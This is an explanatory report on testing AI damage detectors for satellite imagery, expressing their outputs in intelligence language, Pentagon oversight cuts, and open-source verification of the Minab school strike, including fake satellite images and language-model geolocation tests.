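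0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

An agency needs to test a detector on 299 intact sites without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that its false alarm rate is below 1% at similar sites. A hundred sites with no false alarms would only show that the rate was below about 3%.

Good detectors can fail a test that allows no false alarms. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5%, half the agency's limit, would probably raise at least one false alarm in 299 sites. Testing on a larger sample would let the agency allow a few errors with the same assurance.

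| False alarms allowed | Intact sites needed | Chance that a detector with a 0.5% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |

The agency has to choose the row before the test starts. If it tests 299 sites, gets one false alarm, and then keeps adding sites until the detector passes, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The calculation also assumes that errors at different sites are independent. Thirty buildings in one photograph share the same light, season and viewing angle, so the detector may be wrong about several of them for the same reason. A standard correction divides the number of sites by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sites per photograph and ρ measures how strongly their errors are correlated. With 30 sites per photograph and a ρ of 0.1, the 299 sites are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the upper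 bound on the rate would be 3.8%. To match the bound from 299 independent sites, the testers would need about 1,170 sites from 39 photographs.

Agencies also need intact sites that are hard to assess, since quiet suburbs are too easy. The sample should include intact buildings next to ruins, building sites, tent camps, and photographs with snow or long shadows. To claim a false-alarm rate below 1% in each of these five conditions, an agency needs at least 299 sites for each, or 1,495 in all. Someone must also confirm from other evidence that the sites are intact, because a few hidden holes in walls would make correct reports look like false alarms.

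A detector that never reports damage would pass every test so far, so the plan also needs damaged sites. These should include partly damaged buildings, since testing on only flattened ones would make the detector look better than it is. If the detector finds 180 of 200 damaged sites, its detection rate is probably between 85% and 93%.

Even a false alarm rate of 1% may be too high. In the city with 2% of its buildings damaged, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would make 1,800 true reports and 980 false ones, a precision of 65%. To show that it met the stricter 0.2% limit from the first section, a detector would have to be tested on 1,497 intact sites without a single false alarm.

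Finally, the agency should test the detector together with analysts. One group could grade the sites alone and another with the software's output, which would include false reports and leave some real damage unmarked. With about 100 decisions on false reports, the agency could estimate how often analysts accept them to within roughly 10 percentage points. The estimate would be somewhat less precise if each analyst made many of the decisions. The Australian Army project that put wrong labels on a gunner's screen used much the same design. Because an old result is weak evidence about a new model, the agency would have to repeat at least part of the plan after each significant update, although this is expensive.

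### From a model's score to "very likely"

When a detection contributes to an intelligence report, the analyst has to express uncertainty according to Intelligence Community Directive 203. The rule grew partly out of a 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons, which National Intelligence University (2024) says used the language of confidence without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring evaluations of how well agencies expressed uncertainty, and the directive followed in 2007. The current version, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives analysts two sets of terms for likelihood.

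| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so an analyst might write, "The strike very likely damaged the depot," and then, "Our confidence is low because we have one image, taken through smoke."

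Software that automatically turned a score of 0.92 into "very likely" would often be wrong. In the lightly damaged city, only 27% of the example system's reports were correct, so the right word would be "unlikely", even if the screen still showed the uncorrected score of 0.92.

The score also indicates only how closely a building resembles damaged buildings in the training data. The analyst has to judge whether a particular attack damaged the target, and a hole in the roof might be a year old or painted on. The directive requires analysts to consider possible deception, the age of their information and plausible alternative explanations, none of which a model's score normally takes into account.

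The word "probable" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. In American damage assessment doctrine it is a level of confidence between "possible" and "confirmed", while in Directive 203 it is a likelihood of 55–80%. A reader who found "probable damage" on a map could not tell which meaning applied, or whether a person or a program had chosen the word.

The directive also requires analysts to distinguish information from judgement. A damage detector's label is closer to a judgement, but on a map it looks like an observation. A clearer report would state that an image shows debris beside the depot, that a detector flagged the roof, and that 65% of such reports were correct in tests on similar sites. With no other evidence, the analyst could write that damage was likely.

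### Cuts to the testing and civilian harm offices

Testing imagery models requires people to plan tests, check results and question developers. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to shrink from 94 people to 46, according to Military Times (2025). The office independently oversees tests of major weapon systems. It is unclear from public records how much of Maven's software it has examined.

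Hegseth argued that some of the Pentagon test office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of good systems to troops. His order to cut its staff would save $300 million a year, Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported. Delays do keep troops on an older and perhaps worse tool. Former senior officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that faster delivery could weaken independent oversight. Senator Elizabeth Warren urged Hegseth to reverse the order, which she said would lead to lost lives and wasted money, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025).

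Evidence from the first year favours the critics. The Government Accountability Office reviewed the reorganisation in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Scanlon (2026), reporting on the review in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, wrote that the staff cuts meant weapons reached troops with "undocumented shortfalls". An undocumented weakness in a damage detector can be worse than a documented one, because analysts who don't know that a model fails in snow have no reason to check its winter reports by hand.

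The Pentagon then stopped publishing its weapons testing reports, according to Terrill (2026) in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. A smaller office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI was also understaffed. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that it had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

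The Pentagon has also cut back its civilian harm work, which provides another check on the results of strikes. Its inspector general found that work on a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm progressed until early 2025, when officials proposed major changes and began shutting parts of it down, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that meetings stopped, staff left or moved and some funding ended before anyone had formally decided the programme's future. The inspector general warned that the department might no longer comply with a civilian harm policy that federal law requires.

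The department had fully implemented none of the plan's 11 objectives, according to a Lawfare commentary on the same report. That could justify replacing the plan with a simpler one, but not letting the work lapse before a replacement existed. Turse described an AI assistant that the centre was developing. It might speed up the handling of reports, but it would need its own test for missed cases, because nobody looks for the error once a report of civilian deaths has been wrongly dismissed.

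### Rules for software that recommends

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers weapons that select their own targets but not decision-support systems, such as software that recommends targets to an officer. The usual justification is that a person still decides. The two researchers reply that the software has already narrowed the choices by then, and that officers short of time may be unable to verify its recommendations.

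They want the Pentagon to extend the directive, name one person accountable for each engagement that involves such software, and require careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage. Reviewing every target this way would sacrifice much of the speed the Pentagon bought the software for. A compromise would be to match the level of review to the risk, so that a tank in open desert gets less scrutiny than a building in a town.

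In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for tests until the framework is ready. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon run more tests itself instead of relying on vendors, set safety thresholds before buying AI, and measure how well people and AI perform together. Measuring this joint performance would fill the largest gap in testing for damage assessment.

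NGA wants to buy tools faster. Its director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, said in May 2026 that a new office would "take more acquisition risk to reduce our operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'blueprint' coming soon to NGA to help 'operationalize' GEOINT* (2026). She also promised that people would stay involved in the decisions that matter most. The trade makes sense if a new tool is better than the old one, but the agency needs test results to know that. If it buys a detector with an unknown false alarm rate, the analysts who use it take on the risk.

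## How open-source investigators check damage claims

Journalists, human rights groups and UN analysts assess war damage using commercial satellite images, online videos and witness accounts, a practice they call open-source investigation. They usually explain how they reached each conclusion, while the agencies that test damage detectors for the military keep most of their results secret. The bombing of the school in Minab gave open-source investigators an unusually well-documented case.

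### The steps of a check

The main published standard is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the University of California, Berkeley, as a guide to investigating violations of international law. More than 150 experts advised on it, according to the Lieber Institute's *Strengthening Atrocity Cases with Digital Open Source Investigations*. Fortuna's *Berkeley Protocol* (2025) lists the protocol's six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis.

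Investigators save posts before verifying them because posts can disappear. They keep the file, its web address and the time they collected it. They also calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. A matching hash shows that the copy is the one the investigator saved, but not that the picture was genuine.

Investigators next work out where the camera was. They look for fixed features, such as a water tower or a road junction, and match them with satellite images. If a water tower appears directly in front of a building, the camera was somewhere on the line through both. A second pair of aligned objects gives another line, and the camera was where the two lines cross.

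Investigators then work out when the picture was taken. The first upload gives the latest time it could have been taken, and a search for older copies can reveal that it comes from another war. Shadows indicate the time of day. Earlier satellite images can narrow down the date of the damage, because a building that was intact on Monday and in ruins on Friday must have fallen in between.

Investigators combine satellite images with other evidence, which can supply what the images lack. AP (2026) used satellite imagery to check Iranian state television's footage of fresh graves near Minab. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) combined satellite images with information from two people about who attended the school, which no overhead image could have shown. They said it took children from low-income families as well as children of Revolutionary Guard personnel.

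Finally, a second person reviews the work, and the group publishes its finding with a grade. Airwars calls a report of civilian harm "fair" if at least two credible sources support it and "weak" if only one does. UNOSAT, the UN's satellite centre, grades buildings from "possible damage" up to "destroyed". The lowest grade means it is uncertain whether the building is damaged at all, while the others describe how much damage there is, so the scale is not a single measure of severity.

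PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) argues that reporters need a protocol of their own. A newsroom publishes within days and revises its story as more images arrive, as happened with Minab, whereas a court investigator may have years.

### What the images of Minab established

On 4 March, four days after the strike, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) used images from the company Planet to show that a clinic and other buildings near the school had also been hit. Brumfiel and Hurt, who wrote the story, first described the images as low-resolution but dropped that description after adding a newer image.

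NPR asked three outside experts to check the strike points. Two were Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek, who made the radar damage maps of Gaza. The third, Jeffrey Lewis of Middlebury College, thought the pattern was consistent with a precision airstrike because almost every building in the compound had been hit. Lewis also suggested that military planners had not updated their target list after the school was walled off. Anonymous officials later gave the same explanation.

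Scher and Van Den Hoek work in the same laboratory, and all three experts examined the same images, so their agreement was a check on NPR's interpretation but not on the images themselves. Other newsrooms made their own counts, including the BBC, which also used a Planet image. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* gives Reuters' count, and The Online Citizen's *US Tomahawk missile linked to Iran school strike* (2026) gives The Washington Post's.

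| Newsroom | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | Buildings with craters and scorch marks | At least 5 |
| NPR | Buildings hit | 7 |
| Reuters | Separate explosions along about 325 metres | At least 7 |
| The Washington Post | Damaged sites across the area | At least 11 |

The totals can differ and all be right, because one building can have two craters and "the area" may extend beyond the compound. Anyone comparing them first has to choose a common unit, as with the tank counts in Kosovo.

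Video gave investigators evidence that did not depend on Planet. Iran's Mehr news agency circulated a short clip of a missile falling on the compound. Bellingcat worked out where the clip was filmed and identified the missile as an American Tomahawk. AP separately confirmed where it was filmed, according to The Times of Israel's *New clip further implicates US in deadly strike on Iran girls’ school*. Michigan Public reported that the camera was in a housing development under construction across the street.

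NPR's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) gave reasons to think the clip was authentic. The sign at the clinic entrance matched known details of the site, and AI-generated war videos rarely include details of an obscure place. This argument will weaken as forgers learn to start from real pictures of the right location.

BBC's *US missile hit military base near Iran school, video analysis shows* concluded that the missile in the clip probably hit the clinic, about 200 metres from the school, rather than the school itself. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* then examined two more videos, which Iran's foreign ministry had released, and found that the missile in the original clip had probably fallen hours after the school was hit.

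The first new video shows at least ten missiles landing within 50 seconds. Bellingcat traced sightlines past a water tower and other landmarks to an electric substation more than 2.5 kilometres away. The fourth explosion, 14 seconds in, is in the area of the school, but another damaged building stands about 100 metres from the school, and Bellingcat could not determine which of the two the missile hit.

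Shadows suggest that video was filmed between 10:30 and 11:30, and the original clip between 13:30 and 14:30. In late February the sun's direction at Minab changes by about 23 degrees between 10:30 and 11:30, so misjudging a shadow by 10 degrees would shift the estimate by less than half an hour, too little to confuse morning with afternoon. Shadows in a separate video of the smouldering school match about the same time as the first wave. This fits the satellite images cited by Al Jazeera, which show the school still intact at 10:23.

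The new timing made the famous clip weaker evidence about the school. It still shows an American missile hitting the compound that day, but investigators need other evidence to determine what destroyed the school. Bellingcat identified missile remnants as Tomahawk parts but could not verify Iran's claim that they came from the school.

The evidence was strong enough to rule out some rival accounts. Supporters of Iran's exiled royal family blamed a failed Iranian rocket and posted a picture of the supposed launch. New Lines Magazine reported that the picture came from Zanjan, about 800 miles away, and showed snow-capped mountains that are not visible from Minab. The row of strike points was stronger evidence against the story, because one stray rocket could hardly have hit seven buildings. The picture's origin alone did not disprove it, since a rocket could have failed without anyone photographing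 it. President Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, but no American official offered evidence.

Whether the strike was deliberate remained in dispute. Al Jazeera judged that the school was probably targeted intentionally, while Lewis thought an error was more likely. Precise hits are consistent with both views because they indicate that somebody aimed at the building, but not what that person believed was inside.

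### Software chooses where to look

Open-source groups mostly use automated detection to find places that a person should inspect. Bellingcat's radar map of Iran and the Gulf is one example. Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab has used heat readings from NASA satellites to find possible fires in Sudanese villages, then examined photographs of those places for burn marks.

A person normally makes the final judgement about whether a building is damaged. At UNOSAT, for example, analysts mark damage by eye. Scher and Van Den Hoek map entire wars with radar, but for Minab they looked for the marks of individual detonations. Investigators usually require a visible sign, such as a crater, a hole in the roof or a collapse, that was absent from an earlier image of the same building. There is no agreed numerical threshold, and two careful analysts can disagree about a faint scorch mark.

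### Can a language model locate a photograph?

Language models can suggest where a photograph was taken. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* tested the models in August 2025 on 20 pictures from its researchers' own holidays and scored each answer from 0 to 10. Google's AI Mode did best. OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse than the company's older o4-mini-high, and most of the models confidently named a wrong place at least once.

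One picture showed a hotel and a Ferris wheel on the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Only AI Mode identified the town. Several older models answered Scheveningen, another Dutch resort, whose Ferris wheel stands on a pier, and the newer GPT-5 models placed it in France.

A later test on a few hundred pictures found a similar decline. In *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, Goedecke measured a median error of 83 kilometres for OpenAI's o3 and 163 kilometres for the newer GPT-5.4, with o3 placing 58 pictures within 25 kilometres and GPT-5.4 placing 26. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores may no longer apply, but the decline is a reason to test each new version before relying on it.

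*From Pixels to Places* (2025) compared ten models and found that they were better at locating pictures from North America and Western Europe than from regions with less data, where many wars take place. In a test described in Columbia Journalism Review (2025), models were better at finding a picture's location than its date, and a wrong location often led to a wrong date.

A model that is often wrong about locations can still be useful, because its guesses are easy to check. The investigator opens a satellite image of the suggested town and looks for the hotel and the Ferris wheel. A model's claim that a blurred roof has collapsed is harder to check. In the place-name experiment, models reported more damage in intact scenes when they were given the location, so an investigator should ask about damage separately and leave the location out of the request.

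### Fake satellite images of damage

In March 2026 the Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted satellite images that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after it was destroyed. DW's *Fact check: Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) found that the site was a naval base in Bahrain and that the "before" image matched a Google Earth picture from February 2025. The "after" image was AI-generated. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reached the same conclusion.

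A row of parked cars helped expose the fake. AFP reported that the cars were in exactly the same positions in both images, although the "after" image supposedly showed the base more than a year later. Anyone could repeat this comparison without special software.

Fact-checkers exposed several other images from the war.

| What the image claimed to show | How fact-checkers exposed it |
|---|---|
| Burning oil fields in Qatar | A Google Gemini watermark, and smoke that looked wrong for a view from orbit |
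| A bombed refinery in Qatar | Nearly identical smoke plumes pasted over a real layout of oil tanks |
| An American strike on aircraft painted on the ground in Iran | Meaningless coordinates and an invisible watermark |
| A destroyed American base in Kuwait | An invisible watermark, and no match with real images of American bases there |

DW investigated the first two, AFP and Islam (2026) the third (*Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*), and Full Fact the fourth (*Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online*). The invisible watermark is SynthID, which Google adds to images made with its AI tools. Finding it is strong evidence that Google's AI made or edited the image, but its absence is only weak evidence of authenticity, because a forger can use another company's software.

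AFP also mentions fake satellite images from the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan. False claims do not always require AI. In 2025, DW investigated a satellite image that supposedly showed an Israeli research institute after an Iranian missile strike. The image was genuine, but it showed damage that Israel had caused in Iran.

Exposing a fake does not prove that the target is intact. Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain shown in the fake, and genuine images from Planet and Airbus showed damage there.

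A better damage detector would not protect against such images. Even a perfectly accurate detector would report damage in the Tehran Times picture, because the picture shows damage. The investigator first has to establish that the picture is real.

Software for detecting fake images is not yet reliable enough to settle whether an image is real. In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on the same set of real and fake overhead images, then tested them on similar images and on images from new sources and new image generators.

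| Detector | Accuracy, similar images | Accuracy, unfamiliar images | Real images called fake, unfamiliar | Fakes missed, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 82% | 7% | 28% |
| AIDE | 99% | 81% | 18% | 21% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 79% | 21% | 22% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 70% | 32% | 28% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 69% | 46% | 17% |

If a newsroom ran the best of these on 1,000 unfamiliar satellite images, 50 of them fake, it would catch 36 of the fakes and also flag about 67 real images, based on the rates in the table. Only 35% of its warnings would be correct. The false warnings matter as much as the missed fakes, because a government that wants to deny a strike could cite one as proof that a genuine picture of the damage was AI-generated.

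Images sharpened with AI are harder to classify because they start from a real event. The documented examples from the Iran war are photographs taken on the ground. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026) describes a picture of a huge fire near Erbil airport in Iraq. The fire was real but far smaller in the original picture. In another picture, an American pilot who had parachuted into Kuwait has four fingers on each hand. The AFP reporters found the earlier version of both pictures, which is the surest way to see what the software added.

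Sharpening a blurred satellite image could add false detail in the same way, for example by turning a dark patch on a roof into a hole. The hallucinated detection would then be part of the image the analyst sees, so investigators should assess damage from the original file, however blurred it is.

### MizarVision's labelled bases

MizarVision, a company founded in Hangzhou in 2021, publishes satellite images of American bases in which AI has labelled the aircraft and air defences. According to Asia Times, it owns no satellites and buys its images from other companies. During the Iran war it also posted assessments of damage from Iranian strikes on Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar.

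No measurement of the labels' accuracy is publicly known, but one outside check was favourable. *China’s high quality commercial satellites images upend the space-based intelligence balance* (Aris, 2026) reports that an annotated image showed more than a dozen American planes at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, and that the trade publication Aviation Week confirmed this.

That is weak evidence about the system as a whole. If someone checked 12 independent labels and found them all correct, the true precision could still be as low as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level. Labels from one photograph are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. Confirming labels also does not reveal aircraft the software missed. Parked planes are easy to detect because they have a distinctive shape and stand on plain concrete, so success with them is little evidence that the software can assess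 damage.

MizarVision does not disclose where its images come from. The satellite company Vantor says it sells nothing to Chinese entities, and Planet says the images MizarVision posted during the war did not come from its satellites, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026). Without a source and a reliable time for each image, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a label was wrong or correctly marked an aircraft that has since left.

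Some analysts suspect Chinese firms of overstating what they can do. They point out that the American operation to capture Venezuela's president took Beijing by surprise, although MizarVision says it had tracked the military build-up for months. Both could be true, because a satellite can record ships and aircraft gathering without revealing what their commanders intend. Impostors also post under the company's name. The refinery image with the copied smoke plumes came from a fake MizarVision account on X, where the company says it has no accounts.

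The labels could be dangerous without being very accurate. Villanueva (2026) writes in *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence* that American intelligence reportedly believes Iranian forces used MizarVision's images to identify targets. A force planning to attack an air base can use a picture that shows roughly where the aircraft park, even if the software has mistaken one type of plane for another.

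### Open methods or better images

Military analysts have large advantages over outsiders. They can get sharper and more frequent images, and they know which weapon an aircraft fired and where its crew aimed. At Minab they also had the target database, which outsiders could not learn about from satellite images. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reporters that open source was "not the place to determine what did or did not happen."

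But the Pentagon has not published its findings, and when Bellingcat asked about the new videos, US Central Command replied that it had nothing to offer. Open-source work was the only detailed evidence the public could examine. It also improved because others could build on it. Bellingcat's shadow analysis changed the interpretation of a clip that newsrooms around the world had already used, and it included enough detail for sceptics to measure the shadows themselves.

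Official damage totals can also mislead when they are incomplete. The Washington Post (2026) used satellite images to count at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment that Iranian strikes had damaged or destroyed at American military sites, far more than the government had publicly acknowledged. Satellite counts can be too low as well, because an image taken from above may not show damage inside a hangar.

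Investigators who publish their methods can still be wrong. Newsrooms compete to publish first, and several may rely on the same satellite company. Publishing the method helps readers find a mistake in a particular case, but measuring the error rate would require comparing a large sample of past findings, including buildings the investigators had called intact, with what inspectors later found on the ground.

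The most immediate limit on investigators is access to images. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports that Planet first delayed its images of the region by two weeks, then in early April began withholding them indefinitely at the American government's request. Vantor also limited who could use its images of the conflict.

There is a good case for a delay. Villanueva distinguishes evidence, which documents what has happened, from operational intelligence, which helps an armed force decide what to do next. After two weeks, a picture of parked aircraft is much less useful to an attacker, but a picture of a ruined school is still useful as evidence. A delay does leave false claims unanswered for longer. Under the two-week rule, Planet's image of Minab from 4 March would have come out on 18 March, nine days after Trump suggested that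 Iran might have Tomahawks. An indefinite block is harder to justify, because it withholds the evidence long after most of the military risk has passed.

In the same article, which GIJN reprinted from the journalism site Storybench, Bellingcat's head of research, Carlos Gonzalez, said older images still help to locate videos, but without recent ones his team has to qualify its findings more carefully. Free radar images can show that something changed, but seldom what happened to one building. DW's fact-checkers warn that fabricated images can take the place of the missing recent ones.

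Skilled labour is also scarce. Bellingcat credited three researchers for its study of two videos from Minab, and nobody could examine every building in a damaged city that closely. At least eight news and human rights organisations examined the Minab school, but other reported school strikes in Iran drew much less attention. AP reported that, in the first week of the war, Airwars was reviewing three of them and an activist group had reported two more.

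The evidence is also unevenly distributed. Where few people have phones or internet access, there are fewer videos to match with the satellite images. The Berkeley Protocol asks investigators to consider, before they start, how access to online platforms varies with gender, age, ethnicity and geography. An American statute also restricts certain satellite images of Israel unless comparable ones are available from foreign companies. If there is no published evidence of damage to a village, the village may therefore be intact, or nobody may have checked it.
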